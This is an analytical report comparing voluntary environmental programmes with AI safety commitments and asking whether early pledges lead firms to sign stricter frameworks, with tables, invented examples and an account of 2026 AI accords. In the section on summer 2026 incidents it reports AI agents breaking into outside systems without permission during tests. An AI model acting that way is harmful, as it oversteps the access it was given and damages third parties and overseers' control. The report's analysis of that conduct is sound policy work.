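The groups had also differed before anyone signed. Early joiners spent more on dealing with regulators, operated in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws, and were more likely to belong to the industry's trade association. They had also devoted a larger share of their spending to environmental protection, while late joiners had devoted a smaller share than even the utilities that never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suspect that the late joiners signed up to deflect criticism. By then, staying out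 had become embarrassing. A campaign group had put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters partly because it was not in the programme.

It is therefore hard to attribute the early joiners' cuts to the agreement, just as it is hard to attribute the first cohort's higher compliance scores to the White House commitments. The two-step method is supposed to correct for differences between the groups, but it uses political pressure only to help predict early joining in the first step, and not as a separate influence on emissions in the second. If utilities in greener states cut emissions because of local politics, those cuts would be counted as an effect of early joining, so the study provides stronger evidence about which utilities join than about the effect of joining.

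The two studies also differ on motives. The firms that worried most about regulators joined Green Lights late but the Climate Challenge early, probably because the Climate Challenge was the industry's attempt to prevent a climate law, and the utilities with the most to fear from such a law had reason to join first. A company might likewise sign an AI framework early because it cares about safety, wants to look as if it does, or wants to prevent regulation.

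### What remained after the 33/50 programme ended

A programme that has ended offers a better test, because any change that lasts can't be due to a pledge still in force. The EPA launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. Firms pledged to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by the end of 1995. The EPA then closed the programme.

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) followed about 12,000 manufacturing plants until 2013. It used the EPA's invitations to separate the effect of the programme from the keenness of the firms that joined. The EPA first invited 600 firms, chosen by how much of the 17 chemicals they emitted. Firms did not decide whether to be on that list, so an invitation made some of them more likely to join for a reason unrelated to their attitude. The analysis controls for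 the parent company's total emissions in 1990, since heavy polluters were more likely to be invited.

The table gives the estimated effect of participation on the chance that a plant used a given method, in percentage points. "Prevention" means producing less pollution, and "treatment" means destroying or stabilising waste after producing it.

| Method | Chemicals | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
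|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The 17 in the pledge | +9 | −5 | No clear effect |
| Prevention | Others | +16 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Recycling | The 17 in the pledge | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Recycling | Others | +22 | +16 | +20 |
| Treatment | The 17 in the pledge | +35 | +31 | +24 |
| Treatment | Others | +31 | +26 | +23 |

These results are the strongest support for a carry-over effect among the studies discussed here. Participants were still more likely to treat and recycle waste up to 18 years after the programme closed. They were also more likely to do so for chemicals they had never promised to cut. If a pledge can change how a firm handles matters outside the pledge, it could plausibly make the firm more ready to make a second pledge.

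But the extra prevention, which the EPA ranks as the best way to deal with pollution, stopped when the programme did. The firms kept up treatment, which the agency ranks as the worst. McGuire and colleagues suggest that firms had invested in technology, management systems and a way of working that they did not simply abandon. This explanation fits treatment better than prevention, because treatment equipment keeps running once a firm has bought it, whereas prevention often requires new ideas, such as the substitutes that the manufacturer Eaton sought for its chlorinated solvents.

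The case is weaker because the EPA has no figures on these methods from before the programme, so nobody can check whether invited and uninvited firms started out level. Heavy polluters may already have owned more treatment equipment in 1991. The control for 1990 emissions deals with some of this, but a lasting difference between firms could also produce an advantage that is present from the first period and persists for decades. The prevention figures are harder to explain that way, because a permanent difference would not appear in 1991 and vanish in 1996. The programme therefore probably did change behaviour while it lasted.

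More equipment does not necessarily reduce pollution, either. McGuire and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bi and Khanna, which covered the two years after the programme closed and found no effect on emissions.

### Changes that begin before the pledge

The timing of a firm's changes can also help separate the explanations. Most of the changes should come after a pledge if the pledge causes them, but a firm that was already changing may only be using the pledge to announce it.

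Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, applied this test to pledges to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by around 2050. Of 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries, 70 had such a pledge in 2019 and 1,236 had one in 2024. These pledges resemble some AI commitments because the hardest part comes later and outsiders can't easily check whether the firm is on track.

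Dietz and Hastreiter consider three roles such a pledge might play in its first years. It may be mostly for show. It may set a goal while the firm delays action until technology is cheaper or policy is clearer. Or it may serve as a "bridgehead" that leads the firm to take on nearer-term and more concrete obligations, which is close to the carry-over effect that governments hope for with AI.

The study matched firms that pledged with similar firms that had not and compared how each group changed over the same years. It used emissions figures for about 1,600 firms, more careful calculations for about 200, and assessments of how companies manage climate issues.

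Emissions did not fall sharply after firms made a pledge. Most estimates suggest a decline, but they are too imprecise to prove even a gradual one. Firms that pledged improved in some of the more demanding climate management practices, often starting shortly before the pledge and continuing after it. Firms with stronger climate management were also more likely to pledge. On some basic practices, firms without a pledge were catching up, which made the pledge seem to have a negative effect.

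A firm may have started improving early to be ready for its pledge, in which case the prospect of pledging helped, or it may have been improving anyway. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that pledges are part of a gradual change within the firm. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much of the change would have happened without the pledges.

The same problem applies to Anthropic. It counts as having kept its Seoul promise, but it published its safety policy eight months before making that promise, so the promise cannot be the reason it first wrote one.

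### Firms that stay, leave or slow down

A firm that joins a voluntary framework can later lose interest. Callery's *Join In . . . and Drop Out?* examines why firms leave CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies to report their emissions. The study tests three possible reasons for staying: how open a firm is, how much effort it puts in and how much it achieves. Openness and effort strongly predicted staying.

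The result on effort could reflect a carry-over effect, in which a firm that has built a reporting system stays because leaving would waste the work. But firms that care about the climate probably also work harder on their reports and stay longer, so their effort may only be a sign of that lasting concern. Staying in a familiar programme is also easier than accepting a stricter one.

AI developers that lose interest in a voluntary commitment have less need to withdraw than firms that report to CDP. CDP asks for new reports, so a firm that has lost interest has to decide whether to keep sending them. The White House and Seoul commitments don't require such reports, and a company that ignores them is still listed as a participant. An AI developer's loss of interest is therefore more likely to show up as a weaker safety policy or a missed deadline than as a withdrawal.

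*Heterogeneity in Firm Environmental Management Activity* (Hardcopf, 2018) tracked listed American manufacturers from 2002 to 2013 and counted the environmental practices each had adopted, such as staff training and checks on suppliers. On average, firms added practices every year. After news of a spill or other pollution, they added fewer than they otherwise would have. They did not drop existing practices, but the slowdown lasted up to three years, and they do not seem to have caught up afterward. Worse incidents led to larger slowdowns.

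Most firms did less than expected after a public failure, even though a failure would seem to be a strong reason to do more. This fits poorly with the idea that adopting one measure leads a firm to adopt more. However, firms with strong environmental and social records did not slow down. Hardcopf argues that experience gives managers confidence in such measures. That would be carry-over from earlier adoption, but these firms may instead have had more committed managers from the start.

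In a separate analysis of 880 firms, Hardcopf estimated that 40% of the variation in the number of practices came from the passage of time, 34% from the industry and 26% from the individual firm. Lasting differences between firms and industries therefore explain more than half of the variation. Much of the rest may reflect a general rise over those years among firms both with and without a history of adoption. The number of AI frameworks has risen similarly since 2023, and a company can sign many of them just because governments keep asking.

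### From a lenient programme to a stricter one

None of these studies tracks whether the same firms move from a lenient voluntary programme to a stricter one, as governments are counting on AI developers to do. Climate policy would be a good place to study this. Thousands of firms report environmental data to CDP or belong to the United Nations Global Compact, whose members promise to follow its social and environmental principles and report their progress. Some later join the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which requires them to set emission targets and checks those targets. A researcher could compare firms with similar emissions and management, only some of which had joined an easier programme, to see whether those firms were more likely to join the SBTi.

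The ISO standards are a less useful comparison because they cover different subjects. A firm that adopts ISO 14001, on environmental management, after ISO 9001, on quality management, has not adopted a stricter version of the first standard. Such cases would help show whether firms reuse their procedures, but would provide little evidence about whether they accept stricter requirements.

There is some evidence on each of the two climate steps separately. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013), in *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs a Clearer*, studied which firms join the Global Compact, which then had nearly 7,700 business members in 130 countries. Firms that already knew how to report on the matters it covers were more likely to join, presumably because membership was easier for them. This fits a carry-over effect if they learned to report in an earlier programme, but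 they may have learned because a law required it or because their managers liked openness. The Compact is also not a very strict programme.

Van Hilten's (2022) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Why corporates join the Science Based Targets initiative*, combines regressions on Fortune 500 companies with interviews. Companies with a sustainability committee were more likely to join the initiative, and van Hilten suggests that the committee gives top managers the expertise they need to decide. The chief executive's wish to be a leader also mattered, as did pressure from investors, competitors and corporate customers. Earlier pledges might have led a company to create its committee, which then made the next pledge easier, or the committee might only be a sign that the company already cared about sustainability.

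Van Hilten also raises the possibility that experience can discourage adoption, because a conservative company with a mature programme of its own may prefer to keep its existing targets and procedures. This is Van Hilten's expectation, not a measured result.

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the first AI developers to write their own safety policies, and they have also signed the most joint commitments. So far, then, the record does not suggest that having an in-house policy makes a developer less willing to adopt outside frameworks. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that has spent years on its own thresholds may resent having to rewrite them to suit an outside text.

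### When an easy pledge replaces a stricter one

An easy pledge could also make a company less likely to accept a strict one. After signing the first, the company has already received praise, appeared publicly with ministers and gained a response to critics. A stricter pledge would be harder to meet and add less to its reputation. The company may also come to see the easy standard as enough.

The Climate Challenge was openly a substitute for binding rules. The Department of Energy said that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". A year into the programme, the head of the utilities' trade association called it proof that voluntary action worked and said the industry would go on opposing mandates. However, the alternative in that case was a law, and support for the present hypothesis would require evidence that firms use one voluntary pledge as a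 reason to refuse another.

Weak programmes attract firms that change little. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine earlier studies and found that some companies get credit for taking part without sticking to the goals. Weak goals also seemed to contribute. Darnall noted that a participant might meet a programme's requirements while companies outside it had set themselves stronger goals. Kayser and colleagues describe similar findings for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members polluted more than non-members and improved less.

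This shows that an easy pledge can coexist with poor performance, but not that the pledge causes it. Heavy polluters had more reason to join Responsible Care because they faced more criticism. None of these studies measured whether members later turned down a stricter programme that they would otherwise have joined.

The hypothesis depends largely on whether outsiders can tell which firms keep their promises. Signing a pledge is an easy way to quiet critics if they can't, but gives them a standard to use against the company if they can. Kayser and colleagues found that firms that had published misleading information were less likely to join the Global Compact. These firms apparently feared that joining would lead people to look more closely. The effect was stronger for firms that had previously attracted little attention and for those based in countries that expect companies to be open.

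The same has happened to some extent with AI. The Midas Project could criticize xAI's missing safety policy as a broken promise, rather than just a poor decision, because xAI had signed a commitment at Seoul. The criticism did not stop xAI from signing later texts. Meta refused the strict EU Code before it helped write the milder Accord, so the Accord can't have been the reason for the refusal, even though Meta's conduct seems to fit the substitution hypothesis better.

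#### How repeat signing can hide a harmful pledge

An easy pledge could reduce later signing without anyone noticing. Suppose that, in the 200-firm example, signing the first framework now lowers a firm's chance of signing the second by 10 percentage points. Keen signatories would then sign the second with probability 0.8 and reluctant ones with probability 0.2. Firms that did not sign the first would be unaffected.

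Past signatories then sign the second framework 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, while the others still sign 37.5% of the time. Past signatories look far more willing, yet the second framework gets 108 signatures instead of the 120 it would have had without the first. A government that judged the easy framework by the rate of repeat signing would wrongly conclude that it had increased signing.

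An easy pledge may also prepare some firms for stricter terms and give others an excuse to stop there. These effects could largely cancel out, so the average effect could be close to zero even if the pledge influenced individual firms.

### What would distinguish the explanations for AI developers

The cleanest test would be to decide at random which companies to invite first. A government could choose 40 developers, invite 20 of them by lottery to join an easy framework, and later offer all 40 a stricter one. The lottery would spread keen and reluctant companies about evenly across the two groups, so any difference in how many signed the stricter framework would be due to the first invitation or to chance. Governments are unlikely to do this with the leading developers, because they want the most important companies to take part from the start.

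Even that experiment would be too small. Suppose signing the first framework raises the chance of signing the second from 60% to 80%, which would be a large effect, and that every company invited to sign the first does so. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the government would need about 80 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Only a few dozen companies have signed any of the AI frameworks.

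The real record is weaker evidence than a small experiment would be, because governments chose which companies to invite, and an invitation is itself a sign that a company has the traits that lead to signing. Researchers could learn from the EPA's 600 invitations because the agency selected companies by a known rule, total emissions, which they could control for. No such rule is known for the AI lists, and there is no public record of every company invited. Publishing the invitations would take governments little effort and would at least let researchers calculate real acceptance rates.

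Companies also coordinate their decisions. The six that signed the White House Accord settled its text together over lunch, so their signatures are closer to one decision than to six, and counting them as independent observations overstates the evidence.

With three frameworks, the order of signatures gives a little more information. If traits alone matter, an invented firm that signed only the first framework and one that signed only the second each have a 48% chance of signing the third, because either signature is equally good evidence of keenness. But if signing one framework makes a firm more likely to sign later ones, and this effect fades with time, the firm that signed the second should be more likely to sign the third.

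Five AI companies signed the White House text in 2023 but did not sign at Seoul, and none of them has signed a later text. Of the ten that signed at Seoul without having signed the White House text, two have signed a later one. A carry-over effect would produce a difference in this direction, but if the two later signatories were picked at random from the fifteen companies, both would come from the larger group about 43% of the time. Most of the five also don't compete at the frontier, which is enough to explain why they haven't signed a later text.

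We may learn more from changes within a single company. If the leaders who most favored voluntary commitments leave and the company keeps accepting stricter ones, those leaders' beliefs were not the only reason it signed. Inflection AI comes closest to such a case, since it signed at Seoul just after losing its chief executive and most of its staff. The habit of signing may have continued briefly after the people who began it left, though by then Inflection gave up almost nothing by signing.

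The most useful evidence would be records of how companies made these decisions, because a signature alone doesn't show why a company signed. If staff at a developer argued for signing the EU Code because the company had already done half the work for its Seoul policy, that would support a carry-over effect. If the chief executive had decided to sign before anyone looked at earlier commitments, the company's persistent traits would be the better explanation. If executives rejected a stricter text because the company had already signed an easier one, the easier pledge would have replaced the stricter one.

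## How do rivals, the threat of regulation and safety incidents affect what developers sign?

Safety incidents best explain why six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. They signed after a summer in which AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems, and the accord's terms include preventing such intrusions. The threat of federal regulation explains less, because no federal law was close to passing at the time. Competition between developers seems to have affected the terms more than the decision to sign, since rivals who agree on a shared text tend to include only what all of them will accept.

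### What each pressure predicts

A company that signs to head off a law will probably sign when legislators look likely to pass one, as the electric utilities did when they joined the Climate Challenge. It will probably also prefer commitments that cover the same issues as the law but carry weaker penalties. A company that signs to shape the law will probably go on to support a bill that resembles what it signed.

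A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to its rivals unless they hold theirs back too. Developers worried about this can be expected to sign together, ask for common standards, and avoid demanding promises while a major competitor stays out. Competition can also push a company to match a rival's promise so that it doesn't look careless to recruits and customers.

If companies sign commitments to restore trust, we would expect them to sign soon after an incident and the commitments to address what went wrong. We would also expect companies that had incidents of their own to be the most willing to sign. The last prediction is open to doubt, because the manufacturers in Hardcopf's study added fewer environmental practices than expected after a pollution incident.

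### The incidents and the call to slow down

In the best-known safety incident of summer 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission during evaluations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

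These incidents took place during testing, but many safeguards in the developers' own policies apply only when a company releases a model. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* describes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that older company policies had focused on deploying finished models and that the industry now had to pay more attention to how it develops them. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large training run it expected to make a model much more capable.

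On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI development.
3. The United States would seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

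WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had just added to the alarm by resigning with a public warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

Members of Congress had several bills ready. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Another bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. A third addressed rogue agents, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for it.

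None of these bills was likely to pass soon. The House had one week left in session before the midterm elections. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the next day President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". If developers signed only when a federal law was imminent, they would have had no reason to sign that month.

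State regulation was a more serious threat. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a series of state laws on transparency plans and incident reports, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits. In October, California added laws on validating AI auditors. A company that already expected to pay for audits in one state gave up little by promising the president that it would have them done.

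### The pledges to admit outside evaluators

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's steps without waiting for anyone else. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems to assess their safety. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or for an exemption from the antitrust laws that limit cooperation between competitors.

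OpenAI's pledge came second, so it might fit the idea that companies accept a burden only when their rivals share it, but Anthropic's does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains this sort of matching differently, as a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei's account makes his own company look good, but developers do compete hard for researchers. An easily noticed promise could spread this way without any threat of regulation.

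Delay sets a developer back far more than working with evaluators does, and companies want their rivals to delay too. In an essay of 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep cautious developers from losing ground to less cautious ones. It complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable rules, and said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

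OpenAI nevertheless paused. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a post in which Amodei says Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Competition therefore did not prevent either company from acting alone for a while, but it may have a stronger effect on longer delays. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slower pace.

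Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The value of these pledges depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. An evaluator with full access who needs the company's permission to share findings outside it could warn its managers, but not the public or a regulator.

### The White House Accord

The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. It has four layers of controls and audits, the first of which covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine links this wording to the summer's disclosures. Neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments single out the risk that a model will break into outside systems during its developer's tests.

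All three developers that Infosecurity Magazine names as having disclosed such incidents signed the Accord. Google, Nvidia and xAI, which it does not name, also signed, so repairing a company's own record cannot be the only motive. Public alarm about one developer's agents can hurt the whole industry. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the companies had to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

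#### The dispute over the June order

In the spring, before the incidents, the same companies had resisted even voluntary government testing. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May asking developers to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March, each phoned the president to object. They argued that even a voluntary review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump cancelled the ceremony, and the order he signed on 2 June reduced the maximum to 30 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying that the testing scheme must not be read as a mandatory licence.

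Musk and Zuckerberg thus opposed one voluntary scheme in May and signed another, the Accord, in September. The incidents in between may have changed their minds, but the Accord also suited them better. The May draft could have delayed a release for three months while officials tested the model, whereas the Accord sets no waiting period and lets each company choose its auditor. Zuckerberg had also drafted the Accord's first version himself. The incidents may have led him to want an agreement, but his earlier objections explain why he wanted this one.

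OpenAI had supported the 90-day draft. Altman then said the 30-day version "gets the balance right", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, and Google and Anthropic also praised it. So a company's public praise for a scheme is weak evidence of which terms it would have accepted.

#### What the six companies could agree on

The Accord leaves out most of Amodei's plan, and none of its reported terms would slow development. One sentence makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had taken a similar position at a meeting with King Charles that month, where he also opposed a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker.

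Amodei writes that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because an auditor who checks a company's controls may have far less access than an employee. The six signatories included companies that wanted a slower pace and at least one whose leader had argued against a coordinated pause. They settled on audits, which both sides could accept.

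Not every company followed its rivals in signing. Microsoft and Amazon both compete directly with Google, but neither signed, even though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly welcomed "deliberate pacing". If companies simply followed their rivals, at least one of them should have signed.

Competition law also restricts what developers can agree to. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Developers that agreed among themselves to delay their models would take a legal risk, even if the delay made everyone safer. Developers that want their rivals to bear the same costs therefore have a reason to ask for legislation.

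### The dates set on 3 December

The Accord did not include a timetable. Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026 and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
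| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

These dates make the Accord much easier to check, because an outsider can ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor. But some of the wording is softer. For example, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by its date. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

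The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor. A developer that already works with outside evaluators could do that easily, but four weeks is rather short for choosing a new one carefully. None of the reported deadlines is for finishing an audit, so a company could meet them all before anyone outside had examined any of its controls.

Congress may have influenced the timing. In November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the task force's chair asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents. LaCasse reports that industry figures were already pitching their ideas to the incoming Congress, which Democrats will lead. The dates fall just before and just after the new Congress convenes in January. A company worried about new legislation would want an auditor in place by then, but the task force may equally have picked the ends of two months for convenience.

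### The Paris Call

The talks that led to the Paris Call began at the G7 summit in Evian in June. Just before the summit, the American government had forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline over a possible security problem, which showed European governments that it could take a leading model off the market. SecurityWeek reports that the dispute increased European distrust of American dominance in AI. This gave President Macron a particular reason to want the heads of AI companies at the summit.

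Macron presented the text on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Like the Accord, it came soon after the incidents. The signatories promised "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and losses of control, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed without Google or Meta, so they evidently did not insist that every large rival join. The terms were mild enough for them to sign anyway. The threat of law also explains little here, because the EU's AI Act already applied to any developer that offered general-purpose models in France.

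Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work unless regulators followed it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

No signatory seems to have answered CeSIA's criticism directly. The best reply is in the declaration, which calls on governments to develop legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens "in case of large-scale damages". The governments that signed were therefore not offering the declaration as a replacement for laws, although they did not promise to pass any. Macron was less careful when he posted that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,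 took part.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited technology executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 and asked them whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". The Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with British-American relations, then drafted the principles with the companies' help. It published them on 4 December, the day the King received the executives at Buckingham Palace.

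None of the three pressures explains well why the companies joined King Charles III in unveiling the principles. The King cannot make law, and the principles would not bind a rival. The need for public trust comes closest, since appearing beside a monarch who worries about AI is good publicity after a bad summer. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI, who attributes the companies' involvement to the palace's prestige and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China.

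The principles leave the hardest questions they raise to governments. Under the principles, red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, according to Freedom Bunker's account. A developer could support that position and change nothing until governments agree. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI for Countries, nevertheless said that the principles mean safety sets the pace of progress.

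Critics complained that the principles are not binding, and the organisers did not really dispute this. The King said that the principles "are not, and could never be, the final word". He hoped the relationships formed during the drafting would help put them into practice faster.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's presidency of the G20 to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. If he succeeds, the companies could find it harder to object to specific red lines, having already agreed to the idea of them.

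### The circumstances of 2023

Companies made the first White House commitments under nearly opposite conditions. Binding rules seemed close, and there had been no comparable series of break-ins. When the second group of companies signed in September 2023, the White House said in a fact sheet (reproduced by Longterm Wiki) that it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" and working with companies on steps to take in the meantime.

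In July 2023, AI companies promised only to work toward sharing information with governments. Three months later, President Biden's executive order of 30 October compelled developers, including these companies, to report safety test results for the most powerful systems to the Department of Commerce. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, according to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*.

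Trump scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI regulation, which set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* calls the order a significant win for several major developers. By the time Trump hosted the Accord, he had spent much of his term reducing the legal pressure on the companies that signed it.

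Developers therefore signed in 2023, when regulation looked likely and no such incidents had occurred, and in 2026, when incidents had occurred and federal regulation looked unlikely. This shows that neither the threat of regulation nor an incident of this kind is necessary for a joint commitment. It is hard to tell how rivalry affected their decisions, because the companies were rivals in both years and announced their decisions together each time.

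A government can put pressure on a developer without a new law, as Anthropic found in June when it had to take its models offline. Some companies may have signed the Accord to stay on good terms with an administration that could do the same to them. No company has given this as a reason, but companies would be unlikely to disclose it.

### Whether voluntary accords prevent law or prepare it

The Accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and they committed to the measures regardless. Crowell & Moring read this as a refusal to support making them law immediately. Trump concluded that AI companies should police themselves.

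Those who think such accords prevent legislation can argue that a senator who dislikes the Frontier Act can now reply that the leading developers already have auditors. The order of events gives this view some support. The sponsors introduced the Frontier Act, which includes audits, in July, and the companies signed the Accord, which also includes audits, in September. Crowell & Moring note that the two share many principles, but the Accord has no suspension power or penalties, as one would expect if the companies wanted to soften the law.

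Johnson and Trump had both resisted legislation two weeks before the Accord existed, so the Accord did not cause Congress's inaction in September. Some signatories have since asked for legislation. On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models and might impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. That is far stricter than anything in the Accord. His proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI altogether, replied that laws are better than blog posts.

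A company can support federal legislation for reasons other than safety. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have created binding duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but it would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). One federal law might be less of a burden for a developer that faces different rules in California, New York and Illinois. Support for "regulation" is therefore hard to interpret until the company says which bill it would accept and whether it wants to keep the state laws.

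The best evidence that voluntary commitments prepare the way for law is Biden's 2023 executive order, which followed the first commitments by about three months and made one of their themes compulsory. But his officials were already working on regulation when the companies signed, so he might have issued the order anyway. The commitments may have made the order easier to write, but they did not stop a new president from revoking it less than 15 months later.

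The Accord is more likely to weaken a future law than to prevent one. Hendrix cites a survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and a one-page set of promises is unlikely to change their minds. The dispute over a law will probably be about penalties. If the first audits find serious problems and the companies publish them, legislators will have a working audit method and a reason to enforce it. If the reports stay private, the companies can say they have met the Accord, and Congress will have no easy way to tell whether a law is needed.

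## How do compliance routines carry over to later frameworks?

A developer that already has a testing team, a set of tests and a written policy can adopt a later framework that requires the same things at little extra expense. These routines help much less with a requirement that is both new and expensive. California, New York and Illinois have now made many of the voluntary routines compulsory, but none of their laws requires a company to stop work on a model it cannot make safe.

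### Why a second framework can cost less

Suppose a developer signs a framework that requires it to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The company sets up a team, which builds a test suite and writes a policy defining which results would be alarming. Managers add an approval step so that they see the results before the company releases a model. If a second framework also requires tests before release, the company already has all of this and mainly has to compare the wording and fill the gaps.

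An invented example in arbitrary units shows how much this can matter. A framework has ten requirements that each cost 1 to meet, and signing it is worth 5 to any company. An experienced firm already meets seven of the requirements, while a newcomer meets none.

| | Cost of the ten requirements | Cost with one more requirement, priced at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced firm | 3, so it signs | 11, so it declines |
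| Newcomer | 10, so it declines | 18, so it declines |

The experienced firm would still sign if the extra requirement cost less than 2. If it cost 8, the firm would refuse even if it already met the other ten requirements, because signing is worth only 5. Routines should therefore help companies accept small extensions of what they already do, but not a costly new step.

Some costs also recur. A company that has held back a finished model once may have learned how to organise a pause, but it will lose just as much revenue the next time.

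The experienced firm in the example may have built its seven routines for an earlier framework, which would be a carry-over effect, or for its own reasons. Anthropic, for example, had a safety policy before developers made any joint commitment to have one.

### What the published policies have in common

METR lists nine elements that recur in twelve companies' safety policies and records which policies contain each one. Three of the policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already existed when companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the other nine companies could use them as models.

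| Element | All 12 policies | The nine later policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 | 9 |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 6 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | 4 |

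The counts roughly fit the prediction. All nine later policies address oversight and updates, which cost little, but only five include conditions for halting development, which could cost a great deal. Weight security is expensive but appears in almost every policy, probably because companies want to protect their main product from theft. The rarest element is a method for drawing out a model's full abilities. This is much cheaper than a pause, but it requires specialised staff, which some of these companies may lack.

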